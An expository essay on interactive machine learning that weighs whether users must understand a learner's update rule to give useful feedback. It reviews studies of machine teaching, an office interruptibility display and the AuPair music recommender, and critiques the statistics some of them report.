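# Why interactive machine learning needs users who understand the learner

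## Interactive machine learning and the case for understanding the learner

Interactive machine learning is training in which a person repeatedly sees what a model does, gives feedback on it, and sees the updated model. In most machine learning, by contrast, specialists gather data, choose an algorithm, and adjust it over a long cycle, and only occasionally consult the people who will use the model. *Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, describes one such project, in which biochemists reviewed a computer's grouping of protein structures and objected that two proteins belonged together or that a group was too small. The specialists then adjusted the settings and brought a new grouping to the next meeting. In an interactive system, the model changes right after each piece of feedback, and only a little each time, so people with no training in machine learning can steer it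 by trial and error.

Crayons, which Fails and Olsen presented in 2003, was an early system of this kind. The user paints over parts of a photograph, marking some pixels as foreground (a hand, say) and others as background. Crayons trains a classifier on those pixels and shows the classifier's labels for the whole photograph, and the user paints again where the labels are wrong.

Painting pixels is a way of labeling, which means attaching the correct answer to an example. Labels are the most common kind of feedback, but people can also edit features, the properties of the input that a model uses. For example, someone who sees that a text classifier associates the word "job" with news stories can adjust it to associate the word with résumés. In other systems, people give rewards, which are numbers that score what an agent has just done, or rate finished outputs, as they do with films and songs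 on recommendation services. Given the choice, people give much more than labels. Amershi and colleagues describe a 2007 study in which Stumpf and others showed people paper mock-ups of an email classifier's explanations and let them respond freely. Participants made roughly 500 comments, including suggestions for new features and different weights for existing ones.

In *Interactive Machine Learning*, Zhu (2023) uses the term in a second sense, for any learner that selects which data to request or which actions to take. One branch is active learning, in which the machine chooses which examples a person labels.

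### What a user can know

A mental model is a person's picture of how a system works, used to predict what the system will do and decide how to act. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) separate functional mental models from structural ones in *Tell Me More?*. Someone with a functional model knows how to use a system, while someone with a structural model also knows how and why it produces its results. In their example, knowing how to use a computer does not help when it will not switch on.

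For example, a junk-mail filter might weigh the words in each message. A user with a functional model knows that marking a message as junk will make similar messages disappear. A user with a structural model knows that the mark changes the weight of every word in the message. This user hesitates to mark an unwanted advertisement from their bank as junk, because it shares most of its words with the bank's real letters.

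A mental model is sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it includes everything that affects the results. "The filter looks at words" is sound, but it is incomplete if the filter also looks at the sender's address. The same terms apply to the explanations a system shows its users. Kulesza and colleagues warn, citing earlier research, that mental models can be hard to change once formed, even when people know of evidence against them.

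### The argument

In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) argue that users of an interactive system need a correct mental model of it because they shape how it decides. Without one, their feedback "risks wasting annotation effort and ultimately compromising model quality". They take this position from *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015), which describes EluciDebug, an email sorter that shows its reasons and lets users correct them. Their overview covers many similar later systems, including explanatory interactive learning, in which users correct the model's stated reasons as well as its answers.

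Feedback changes a model only through an update rule, regardless of what the user meant by it. The model and this rule together are called the learner here. The effect of a correction depends on the rule and on what the model has already learned. A user who knows neither of these cannot foresee the effect, so some corrections will waste effort by changing nothing, and others will change the wrong thing. Watching the model respond helps, but Teso and colleagues point out that users of a system like Crayons can reconstruct its logic only roughly from changes in its behaviour, which makes it hard to anticipate what feedback to give next.

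An example in *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) shows how much the right training data can depend on the learner's update rule. A teacher wants a learner to find the slope of a straight line through zero, which is 2, and shows it one point on the line, x = 1 and y = 2. A learner that uses ordinary least squares, which picks the line closest to the data, arrives at 2. A learner that uses ridge regression, which also penalises large slopes, arrives at xy / (x² + λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, that is 1, half the true value. To get a slope of 2 out of this learner, the teacher has to show it y = 4 at x = 1, a point that is not on the line. Only a teacher who knows about the penalty could tell which point to use.

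### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong version of this argument is that feedback is useful only when the user understands the learner. The weak version is that understanding the learner makes feedback more useful.

Teso and colleagues lean towards the strong claim when they write that proper interaction requires an understanding of the model's logic. But they say only that uninformed feedback "risks" doing harm, and they grant that a functional understanding is often enough. Sokol and Flach (2020) nearly agree in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*. They say users of a film recommender have to understand how their input affects it, for instance whether "liking" a film takes effect at once and whether it brings up films with the same cast. They think a structural understanding would be ideal but a functional one is often enough. This is a large concession, because if it is right, most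 users need to know what their feedback does but don't need to know how the model works internally.

The two claims need different evidence. The strong claim would be refuted by one good counterexample in which users with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how the learner works still gave feedback that improved the model on a held-out test set (examples kept out of training and tuning). Supporting the strong claim would require evidence that such users fail across many systems and many kinds of feedback.

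To test the weak claim, researchers would give one randomly chosen group of users a better understanding of the learner, check that their mental models improved, and compare the models they train with those trained by other users. Everyone would use the same learner and give feedback in the same way. A correlation between understanding and results would prove little, since keen users may both learn more about a system and work harder on it, and a model that performs well may be easier to understand. Comparing a system that provides explanations and accepts detailed corrections with one that does neither would also be insufficient, because the corrections alone could produce the better result.

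### Finding a cut-off

A small numerical example shows how much understanding the learner could help. A learner must find the cut-off between two classes, "below" and "above", on a scale from 0 to 100. The true cut-off is 62. The learner fits every label it has, and places its own cut-off somewhere between the highest point labelled "below" and the lowest point labelled "above". Once the gap between those points is no wider than 1, the learner's cut-off is within 1 of the true one.

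A teacher who knows the cut-off and how the learner generalises needs to give only two labels, marking 61.5 as below the cut-off and 62.5 as above it.

A machine that chooses its own questions can locate an unknown cut-off by querying the midpoint of the remaining gap, such as 50, then 75, then 62.5. Each answer halves the gap, so a gap of 100 shrinks to about 1.6 after six answers and about 0.8 after seven. The machine therefore needs seven answers to bring the gap below 1.

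Labelling random points works far worse. With n random points on the scale, the nearest one below the cut-off is on average about 100/n away, and so is the nearest one above. The gap around the cut-off is therefore about 200/n, and narrowing it to 1 takes about 200 labels. Zhu and colleagues use the average spacing between neighbouring points, which would suggest 100 labels, but the cut-off is more likely to fall in a wide gap than a narrow one, and this doubles the figure. With 200 labels, the gap would average about 1, but in about four runs out of ten it would still be wider than that.

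The differences grow as the required precision increases. To find the cut-off to within 0.01, random labelling needs about 20,000 labels, the midpoint method needs 14, and the informed teacher still needs two.

### The objection from active learning

The same numbers also support an obvious objection. An informed teacher needs 198 fewer labels than random labeling, and active learning achieves 193 of that reduction with a user who understands nothing about the learner and only has to label each queried point correctly. On this evidence, it makes more sense to build learners that choose useful points to query than to teach people how learners work.

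Active learning has drawbacks that a count of labels doesn't measure. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment by Cakmak and others in which people taught a robot by example. The robot's constant questions annoyed its teachers and weakened their understanding of how it learned, and some said they had begun to "turn their brain off". More importantly, the objection covers only the labels a machine asks for. Much of the feedback in interactive systems consists of corrections that users volunteer. Users decide what to correct and how, and no algorithm has checked beforehand whether their choices are useful.

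If a learner has seen a "below" label at 45 and an "above" label at 80, the true cut-off could lie anywhere in that range of 35. Suppose the learner sets its cut-off at 50, and the user notices that it gets 51 wrong and corrects it. The correction is accurate, but it only narrows the range to 29, whereas a correction at 61.5 would have narrowed it to 18.5. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016) describe the same problem in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, which develops a theory of people who search for a model's mistakes. A valid counterexample can lie so close to the model's current boundary that it yields no useful information, so their algorithm has to direct the search to where counterexamples are informative. With that direction, the gains over only answering questions can be exponentially large.

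In this example a true label can be useless, but only a user who misjudges the learner's rule can do damage. Suppose a user thinks the learner shifts a little towards each correction, and tries to push it upwards by marking 70 as below. Such an exaggeration was what the teacher needed with the ridge learner. This learner instead treats the label as true and moves its cut-off above 70, past the true value of 62, and no honest label can bring it back. Richer feedback probably makes such mistakes more harmful. Teso and colleagues warn that corrections to a model's reasons carry more information than labels do, so mistakes in them can affect the model in more ways.

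### How people do when they choose the examples

Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016), in *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*, gave the cut-off problem to people online. Participants had to teach a simulated robot the most they would pay for a car, using as few examples as they could. The limit was $19,000, on a scale from $10,000 to $30,000. Two examples are enough, $19,000 as acceptable and $19,001 as unacceptable. Of the 38 people who chose their own examples and made no labelling errors, 12 gave exactly those two and 11 gave more than they needed. The other 15 stopped before the robot had enough examples to identify the limit. In a separate group, the machine chose which prices to ask about, and everyone finished in 14 questions.

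Some of the comments point to wrong mental models. One person entered the lowest acceptable price as well as the highest, as if the robot were learning a range. Another added a lower price to show the robot that "you can go down", which the robot didn't need. When the researchers showed people model answers for other price limits, more of them found the two best examples. On a harder version of the task, with a lower and an upper limit, a step-by-step explanation of how the robot narrowed down the possibilities worked even better. The researchers assigned people to these conditions at random, so this is decent evidence for the weak claim, though from a toy problem. But 12 people taught the robot perfectly without any lesson, which counts against the strong claim.

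The harder version also shows that a person can help the learner without knowing much about it. The acceptable prices now ran from $1,260 to $1,360 on a scale from $500 to $1,500, and the machine needed 14 questions to find its first acceptable price. A person who volunteered one acceptable price made that search unnecessary.

People may not need a structural mental model to teach well, either. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, found that people often do not choose the best examples on their own, and that instructions on which examples to choose substantially improved their teaching in three kinds of problem. People can follow such instructions without knowing why they work. But whoever writes them needs to understand the learner, because the best examples for one learner can be poor ones for another.

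In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Nobody began near the boundary, which is the best place to start in the cut-off example. Most began with the easiest object to grasp, and many then worked inwards from the extremes. This is a poor strategy for a learner that attends only to graspability, but a learner might also attend to colour, weight or other properties. Two objects that barely differ in graspability will still differ in those, so most of the rules that fit both examples will be about the wrong property. Khan and colleagues prove that starting near the extremes is better when such a learner picks at random among the rules that fit. Their participants may have been teaching sensibly for a learner they had wrongly imagined, or for one that worked more like a person.

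Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching a black-box learner*, proved that a teacher who does not know which properties the learner uses, and gets no response from it, may have to label every example, even where two labels would have been enough for a teacher who knew. They also proved that the teacher can avoid most of this extra labelling by testing the learner's predictions between lessons and choosing new examples based on its mistakes. The number of labels then exceeds the ideal by a factor that grows only with the logarithms of the number of examples and the number of possible rules. This counts against the strong claim if "understanding" means knowing the learner's inner workings, since the teacher finds out only what the learner currently gets wrong. However, the teacher has to check the learner's prediction on every example in each round, and Dasgupta and colleagues consider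 the method better suited to teaching machines than people.

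## An office door display: what people come to believe about a trained system

The people who taught the car-price robot had only a few minutes with it. Users of everyday systems have much longer, and in *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) expected such users' beliefs about a system to improve with time. They spent six weeks in a university's human resources department, where they put screens outside four managers' offices to show how interruptible each manager was. Every week or so, they asked eight of the managers' staff how they thought the screens worked.

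The staff only read the screens. The managers had trained the system, but Tullio and colleagues left them out of these interviews because they could watch and even influence their own estimates, and so might learn more about the system than they would through ordinary use. This limits the study's value to the argument about interactive machine learning, since only the managers' beliefs could have affected the model. The study can show how wrong beliefs persist, but not how they affect the model's training.

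### How the system learned

For three months before the screens went up, the system asked each manager once an hour how interruptible they were and used the answers as labels. Software on each manager's computer also recorded keyboard and mouse activity, events in the windows on the screen, nearby wireless access points, and sound. It turned these into candidate features, such as whether a signal was present now, had been present recently, or was above a threshold. The system then built a separate model for each manager by discarding features that were noisy or nearly duplicated others, trying different sets of the rest, and keeping the set that best predicted that manager's answers.

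Tullio and colleagues estimated that the models' accuracy ranged from 93.8% to 98.2%. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which means training on nine tenths of the answers, testing on the remaining tenth, and repeating this for each tenth. The figures probably overstate how well the system worked. There were only 58 to 163 answers per manager, and for one manager a screen that always showed "do not disturb" would have been right more than 85% of the time. Managers probably answered few prompts while out of the office, so the training data would have contained few examples of empty offices. The system could not detect whether anyone was in the room, and staff often complained that this made its estimates wrong. They rated their agreement with its estimates at an average of 2.75 on a five-point scale.

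The system could have kept learning, but Tullio and colleagues froze it after training so that they could compare people's beliefs with a system that didn't change. This also made the staff's task easier than that of most users of interactive machine learning, who have to understand a model while it changes.

Each screen showed a colour on a scale from red (very uninterruptible) to green (very interruptible), with yellow in the middle when the model rated both equally likely. In one of the department's two buildings, the screens also listed up to three features that contributed most to the current estimate, in phrases such as "talking detected". Tullio and colleagues left out features they could not put into plain words. For one manager, the model was 86.5% accurate with the remaining features, against 98.2% with the full set.

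### Asking people what they believe

Nobody can observe a mental model directly, but *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) lists many ways to elicit one. Researchers can ask people to think aloud while they work, draw a diagram of the system, or find the mistakes in a faulty explanation of it. They can also ask people to predict what the system will do in new cases, and why. Interviews let researchers probe particular beliefs, but the results depend heavily on the interviewer's skill, and people often overestimate how well they understand a complex system. For interactive machine learning, prediction seems the most relevant test, because a user choosing a correction has to predict its effect. Researchers have not settled on a method, though. A workshop proposal, *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), still asks which methods suit current AI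 systems and how to capture mental models that keep changing with use.

Tullio and colleagues interviewed each person once before the screens went up and four more times at roughly weekly intervals. In the last four interviews, they asked what the computer could sense, how much each input mattered, how the system combined the inputs, and how this fitted what the person had seen at the door that week. Staff could also fill in a short survey on the touchscreen before knocking, and the interviewers used their answers to remind them of particular visits.

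The researchers checked beliefs about sensing by comparing the inputs each person named with those in the real model. Beliefs about reasoning were harder to score, so they broke each description into parts, such as yes/no conditions, lists of priorities and patterns learned from the past, and then grouped similar descriptions.

### What changed and what stayed

Before the study, the staff mostly looked at the manager's door to judge whether they could interrupt. A closed door meant "do not disturb". If it was open, they listened for talking and considered who was there and what it was about. They would interrupt a chat about last night's football but not a business call. Some also checked the manager's online calendar to save themselves a walk.

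The system could detect talking, but not whether the door was open, who was in the room, what they were discussing, or what was in the calendar. Yet the calendar was among the inputs staff most often believed it used. One manager's model came closest, using whether calendar windows were on the screen but not the appointments in them.

The staff gradually dropped many of these ideas. By the final week, they named on average only 1.75 of the inputs they had named in the first week. The number of correct inputs on their lists hardly changed, from 2.1 to 2.0, so their mental models became sounder, with a larger share of correct beliefs, but no more complete. Some of this improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the early interviews included the one before the screens went up, when people could only guess.

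People did not always have good reasons for ruling things out. One person decided, correctly, that the system had no cameras, because they would be "too Big Brother". Another had a conversation in her manager's office, saw no change on the screen, and concluded that the system did not use sound. This was a sensible test, but talking was important in all four models. The estimate combined several inputs, so a change in one might not visibly change the colour.

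Seeing the features made no detectable difference. People would learn from the screen that the system used wireless access points, for example, and then fail to mention it the following week. Sound was almost the only input they learned about this way and remembered. However, the study had only four interviewees in each building, and they worked for different managers, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

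Beliefs about how the system reasoned barely changed. Two people thought it went through a list of questions, such as whether the manager was on the phone and whether there were voices in the room. Two thought it recognised what the manager was doing, such as browsing the web or working on a large spreadsheet, and looked up how important that was. Three thought it compared current activity with levels recorded during training. This was closest to the truth, and two of the three had never seen the features. The last person thought the manager set the colour by hand.

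Participants described much the same mechanism at each interview. When the screen did something unexpected, they added to their explanation instead of rethinking it. One person, who had seen a screen jump between colours, explained this by adding a "confused" state to their description of the system.

The participant who believed in manual control kept that belief for the whole study. When an interviewer asked why the screen might be red while the manager was free, this participant suggested that the manager had finished a task but "hadn't hit the key". The screens in the participant's building listed features, which the participant thought were there to justify the manager's choice of colour. The belief had some basis, because the managers had reported their interruptibility on their computers during training. But they had stopped doing so before the screens went up, and the participant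 had never seen any sign of a manual control. Kulesza and colleagues later found that wrong beliefs also persisted among users of a music recommender.

### Why the beliefs lasted

Tullio and colleagues discuss an explanation from the psychologist Neville Moray, who studied people operating complex machinery. In Moray's account, operators build a mental model that is smaller than the real system because it merges several parts into one, so that a group of pumps, for example, becomes "the cooling system". In *A lattice theory approach to the structure of mental models* (1990), Moray describes this as a homomorphism, a mapping that can send many parts of the real system to one part of the mental model while keeping the causal relations between them.

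Such a model is easier to think with and still predicts most of what happens. It goes wrong if the system changes so that the mapping no longer fits. It also causes trouble when the operator has to work backwards from a merged part, because several real parts correspond to it. Someone who has merged talking, typing and open windows into "the manager is busy" can predict a red screen fairly well, but cannot tell which of the three made it red.

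An operator who has used a model like this for a long time may become so confident in it that they make a surprising event fit the model when they should change the model. Moray called this "cognitive lockup". *Developing a Model of Cognitive Lockup for User Interface Engineering* (Mioch, Looije and Neerincx, 2010) uses the term more narrowly, for the tendency to deal with problems one at a time. In 1972, for example, the pilot of an Eastern Air Lines flight was so occupied with a landing gear fault that he missed warnings that the plane was losing height. Hoffman and colleagues call the arguments people use to protect a simplified understanding "knowledge shields". The claim that the manager hadn't hit the key is a good example.

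Tullio and colleagues doubt that Moray's theory fits the staff they studied. The theory describes experts who know a system well, and these people had used the screens for only about five weeks. Several said at the end that they had little confidence in their explanations. Tullio and colleagues suspect instead that the screens gave the wrong kind of information. A list of features shows people what the system uses, but not how it combines those inputs or how that combination relates to the training.

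This second explanation is more convincing, partly because the staff saw little that could have corrected them. A screen turning red while someone is talking in the office is equally consistent with a rule about voices, a list of important activities and an unusually high level of sound. Only the belief in manual control clearly conflicted with what the screens showed. The staff also seldom discussed the system among themselves, because some worried that this would be cheating, so they rarely heard other theories.

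The interviews may have contributed too. Tullio and colleagues had people explain the whole system each time, and they take the similarity of the answers as a sign that the method was reliable. But people may also have repeated what they remembered saying the week before.

### Learning with a score

People can learn faster when they see more and have something at stake. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) had 45 online workers play a game with 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, participants could listen to a short passage of spoken French sentence by sentence and read a machine translation of each sentence into English. They could replace any translation they distrusted with a professional one. A separate AI system then answered the question using only the English text.

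A correct answer earned up to 12 points, but replacements reduced this in proportion to how much of the passage they covered. In a four-sentence passage, replacing one sentence left 9 points, replacing two left 6, and replacing all four left none. Participants lost 6 points if they overlooked an error that led to a wrong answer. To score well, they had to work out which mistakes the translator was likely to make and which of those could lead to a wrong answer.

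On average, their points and correct answers rose over the 16 questions, and the gap between the points they earned and the most they could have earned shrank. They were best at learning to notice incomplete or unnatural English and errors caused by noisy or similar-sounding speech. Practice at the game may explain some of the gains. But people with only basic French earned slightly fewer points over time, and they tended to replace more sentences to avoid the penalty.

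Extra information had mixed effects. Participants who also saw a transcript of the French averaged 49.8 points, compared with 46.9 for those without help. The transcript most helped people with intermediate French, while fluent speakers did worse with it, perhaps because they listened less carefully. Other participants saw likely translation errors highlighted. They got the most correct answers but averaged only 38.5 points, because they often replaced whatever was highlighted. Each condition had only four to seven people at each level of French, so the differences between these groups are uncertain.

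These results don't contradict the office study, because Han and colleagues use "mental model" to mean knowing where a system succeeds and fails. Their participants could do well without any idea how the translator worked. They improved their functional mental models, while the beliefs that stayed fixed in the office study were structural.

The two groups could also observe different things. People who knew French could compare what went into the translator with what came out, and they had a score on every question. The office staff saw a colour and sometimes three features. They could not see most of what the sensors recorded, and although they could find out whether the manager was free, nobody scored their guesses about how the system worked. The participants with basic French were like the office staff in one respect, since they could hear the input but understood little of it. Users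 of Crayons, the image classifier that people train by painting, fall in between. They can see the photograph and the classifier's labels, but they get no score to show whether a different brushstroke would have taught it more.

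## AuPair, a music recommender explained to half its users

The office staff could not change what appeared outside their managers' doors, so their misunderstandings did not harm the system. AuPair, an internet radio service, let users correct its music choices. Kulesza and colleagues built it for their 2012 experiment and explained how it worked to half of its users. They describe the experiment as the first empirical study of how mental models affect attempts to "debug" an intelligent agent, meaning to deliberately adjust its reasoning to match what the user expects.

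### How AuPair chose songs

A user started a station by naming one artist, and AuPair played songs by similar artists. It had more than 36,000 songs by about 5,300 artists, pooled from the researchers' own collections. It judged similarity by the words people used to describe an artist's music, which came from sources such as music charts and Facebook pages. The Echo Nest, the database behind AuPair, also held measurements of each recording, such as tempo, loudness and energy.

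Users could rate a song on a five-point scale or say what was wrong with it, such as that it was too mellow and the next should be more energetic. They could also give the station general guidelines, such as to prefer garage rock or never to play songs from the 1980s. When a user asked for a word such as "energetic", AuPair gave it more weight in its measure of similarity and so moved towards artists whose descriptions contained it. This kind of feedback is more like changing a setting than labelling an example, and its effect is probably easier to predict.

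Some words steered AuPair's recommendations much better than others. AuPair weighted words by tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a standard measure of how well a word distinguishes one document from the others. Here, a document is the set of descriptions of one artist. A common version of tf-idf multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a document by log(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word.

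Suppose "oldies" appears in the descriptions of 1,000 of the 5,300 artists, and "Merseybeat", the guitar pop of early-1960s Liverpool, appears in the descriptions of 20. The natural logarithm of 5,300/1,000 is about 1.7, and that of 5,300/20 is about 5.6. If both words occur equally often in descriptions of the Beatles, "Merseybeat" counts more than three times as much. It also leads to 20 artists instead of 1,000. A Beatles fan who asks for "oldies" gives AuPair true information that barely narrows the search, like the user in the cut-off example who corrects the learner at 51.

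### The two tutorials and the score

The 62 participants were 18 to 35 years old, and only one had any background in computer science. The same researcher read them all a 15-minute scripted tutorial on how to use AuPair. Thirty, chosen at random, then had another 15 minutes on how it worked. To decide what to teach, Kulesza and colleagues went through every action a user could take and described how the recommender would respond. The lesson covered tf-idf, where the descriptive words came from, and how software extracts features such as tempo from a recording. The other 32 had the same amount of hands-on practice but no substitute lesson, so the extra attention could account for some differences in attitude.

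Participants then used AuPair wherever they liked. Kulesza and colleagues asked them to use it for at least two hours and create at least three stations before returning on the fifth day.

On the first and last days, everyone answered six multiple-choice questions. For each, they chose which of four actions would best achieve a goal, such as hearing more artists similar to the Beatles. They also said how many options they could rule out, which gave a confidence rating from 1 to 4. A right answer added this rating to their score and a wrong answer subtracted it, so scores could range from -24 to +24. For example, someone who got four questions right with ratings of 4, 4, 3 and 2, and two wrong with ratings of 3 and 1, would score 13 - 4 = 9.

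These questions test prediction, but they don't distinguish structural from functional mental models, since someone could know which action works best without knowing why. The extra lesson also covered the same user actions as the questions, which gave the trained group an advantage.

### Understanding and confidence

The trained group had sounder mental models on both the first day (p = .004) and the last (p < .001), where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the lesson had no effect. The results were nearly the same when Kulesza and colleagues ignored the confidence ratings, so the trained group knew more and wasn't just more confident. The 15-minute lesson taught people something about a fairly complicated recommender, and they still knew it five days later.

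Participants learned little about AuPair by using it. Neither group's average score changed significantly over the five days, whereas people in Rebecca Fiebrink's work with gesture recognisers learned how the system behaved through repeated use. The untrained group nevertheless became more confident in their explanations of how AuPair worked. On the first day, they rated their confidence at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.6 in the trained group. By the last day, the ratings were 5.25 and 5.3, and the difference was no longer significant. This is a problem when users give feedback, because someone who feels sure of a wrong idea has little reason to test it.

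The lesson did not seem to overwhelm anyone, as the two groups reported similar mental effort. Of the 30 trained people, 22 became more confident in their ability to use unfamiliar software, compared with 16 of the 32 untrained people. Kulesza and colleagues call the gain significant because 22 out of 30 is more than an even split would produce, but comparing the two groups directly gives a weaker result (p of about .06). When participants picked adjectives to describe AuPair, the untrained group's complaints included "confusing" and "overwhelming", while the trained group's included "simplistic" and "annoying".

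### Did the stations get better?

Kulesza and colleagues had no objective measure of how good the stations became. They argue that none can exist for personal recommendations, because only the listener can judge them. So on the last day, they asked people how satisfied they were with the playlists and whether the result had been worth the effort of adjusting the computer.

The study could still have made this personal measure a controlled one by asking each person to rate a blind mix of songs, half from the station they had adjusted and half from an untouched station that started with the same artist. Satisfaction with the playlists also depended on the size of the library. One user praised AuPair but said it needed more music. Pandora, a commercial radio service, had more than 80,000 artists at the time.

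The table gives the main results. "Improvement" is a person's last-day score minus their first-day score. A correlation, r, runs from -1 to 1. R² is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for.

| What Kulesza and colleagues compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction in the trained and untrained groups | p = .129 |
| Satisfaction and soundness | R² = .02, p = .272 |
| Satisfaction and improvement | R² = .06, p = .053 |
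| Feeling that the effort was worthwhile, and improvement | R² = .07, p = .041 |
| Number of actions and improvement, trained group | r = .39, p = .031 |
| Number of actions and improvement, untrained group | r = .01, p = .952 |
| Time spent and improvement | r = -.27, p = .032 |
| Satisfaction and feeling that the effort was worthwhile | r = .73, p < .001 |
| Satisfaction and number of actions | r = -.13, p = .293 |

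The first row matters most for the weak claim, that understanding the learner makes feedback more useful. Kulesza and colleagues assigned the extra lesson at random, the lesson improved people's mental models, and everyone used the same recommender with the same controls. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction. If the groups were entered in the same order as in the earlier tests, the sign of the result means the untrained group was slightly more satisfied. Having the lesson also didn't predict whether people found the effort worthwhile. The lesson may still have helped, because an experiment with about 30 people in each group can reliably detect only a fairly large difference, of about 0.7 standard deviations.

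Soundness did not predict satisfaction either, since people who understood AuPair well at the end were not significantly more satisfied than people who understood it badly. Kulesza and colleagues therefore rely on improvement, writing in their abstract that those who improved most were "significantly more likely to make the recommender operate to their satisfaction". But the correlation between improvement and satisfaction just misses the usual .05 threshold for significance. The correlation between improvement and users' ratings of whether the effort was worthwhile is significant, though improvement accounts for only 7% of the variation. With nine tests in the table, one or two such results could easily be due to chance. After a standard correction for the number of tests, only the correlation between the two opinion questions would remain significant, and it does not involve mental models.

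Improvement is also an odd measure here, because someone who goes from -4 to 6 improves by 10 points, while someone who scores 18 both times doesn't improve but understands AuPair far better. Neither group improved on average, so some people's gains roughly cancelled out other people's losses. On a test of six questions, many of those changes could come from guessing.

Kulesza and colleagues find further support in the usage logs. In the trained group, people who improved more also took more actions to adjust or check their stations, and across both groups, people who improved more spent less time on AuPair. The researchers take this as a sign of efficiency. However, they count asking for the next song as an action and listening as time spent, so someone who skips impatiently through a disappointing station and then switches it off would also show many actions in little time.

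### Which came first

Even if the link between improvement and activity is real, people may have learned more about AuPair because they adjusted their stations more. Kulesza and colleagues reply that the untrained group should then have shown the same link, and it did not.

This reply depends on a real difference between the two correlations, .39 and .01, which Kulesza and colleagues did not test. A standard comparison gives a p of about .13, so groups of this size could differ this much by chance. Even a real difference would not settle the matter, because the lesson may have prepared people to learn from their adjustments. Activity would then improve understanding only among the trained participants, which would produce the same correlations.

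The researchers also consider whether the lesson was unhelpful and the most effective users learned by using AuPair. They think this is unlikely because AuPair did not explain its decisions. But users could look up a song's features and hear what the station played after each change, and they could have learned from both. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of explainable AI research, calls the experiment perhaps one of the cleanest comparisons of explanation with no explanation, but reports that the trained group was no better at correcting the recommender and that the most effective participants may have learned through use.

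A later experiment isolates one step of the argument much better. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and had people listen to random songs on it in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing. Among the 657 people in the analysis, those told about likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs, and those told about listening time rated 6.4.

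People who heard about listening time also rated fewer songs than those who heard nothing, even though their instructions did not mention ratings. So they were probably acting on a belief about the algorithm, not just doing what the researchers seemed to want. If a recommender learns from ratings, a user with the wrong mental model might give it only about half as much useful feedback. But Cen and colleagues did not measure whether different feedback led to better recommendations.

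Their result fits what people say about everyday services. In *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?*, Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 users and found that people change how they interact with recommenders to steer them. But steering a recommender doesn't always make people feel in control. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025), 12 of 19 interviewees felt they had limited control over the recommenders they used, and one said that understanding the algorithm's logic "did not translate into feeling in control". AuPair's users at least had plenty of controls for applying what they knew.

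Ghori and colleagues also cite the AuPair experiment as showing that users with a sound mental model can help correct a recommender, which is a stronger claim than the experiment's results support.

### How sound and how complete an explanation should be

A human tutor explained AuPair, but most systems have to provide their own explanations. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) studied what such explanations should contain, looking at soundness and completeness separately.

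They built a new recommender for this. Each of the 17 participants named five artists, and the recommender found the 15 people with the most similar taste among about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm. It took the 20 other artists those people played most and collected 25 popular songs by each. To choose among these 500 songs, it used 100 decision trees, each a branching series of questions about features such as loudness and tempo. The trees had learned from songs that similar listeners played and songs that very different listeners played. The recommender then picked the eight songs it was most certain the participant would like.

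The explanations were on paper. The soundest version showed a sample of the recommender's 100 trees. A less sound version showed a single tree trained to imitate all 100. The least sound showed a tree with only one feature, so it might attribute a song's recommendation to loudness alone. The most complete version showed all 15 similar listeners, how certain the recommender was, and a flow chart of the whole process. The least complete showed five similar listeners and left out the certainty and the flow chart. Everyone got a full list of the features.

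Four people received explanations that were sound and complete, four received sound but incomplete ones, and four received complete but unsound ones. The other five received explanations that were moderately sound and moderately complete. After each song, a researcher asked participants why they thought the system had chosen it. The same recommender chose everyone's songs, and only the explanations were simplified. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, wrongly says that the simplified models gave less correct recommendations.

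Kulesza and colleagues scored each person's mental model from 0 to 10, based on correct statements minus incorrect ones. The best score was 8.4, and people with sound and complete explanations had three of the top four scores. Most people with the middle version were near the bottom. This surprised the researchers, who had expected so much detail to overload people and the middle version to work best.

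People with complete but unsound explanations had the second-highest average, and those with sound but incomplete ones were among the worst, so Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness matters more than soundness. With four people in each group, one or two different participants could have changed that order. No group had explanations low in both qualities, so comparing everyone who had sound explanations with everyone else also mixes in differences in completeness. The fairest comparisons change one quality and hold the other high. They suggest that each quality helps, since the group with sound and complete explanations did better than the groups that lacked one of them.

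The drawback of sound explanations was that people who saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often as the others (7.0 times per person, against 3.3). The researchers suspect that the trees took up people's attention, because those who saw them looked at the flow chart only about half as often as those with the one-feature explanation. But half of the people who saw the real trees never received the flow chart, which could fully explain why the group looked at it less.

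Oversimplified explanations mainly harmed people's understanding of the parts they simplified. People with one-feature explanations understood well how the recommender found artists, which their explanations described accurately. But in the final questionnaire, none of them correctly described how it chose songs. Neither did anyone with sound but incomplete explanations, even though they saw the real trees.

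All 17 participants also assumed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they all had the list of features. One person read the list several times, asked whether the computer considered lyrics, read the list again, and decided it probably did not. The office staff had made a similar mistake about their managers' calendars, but nobody had given them a full list of what the system could sense.

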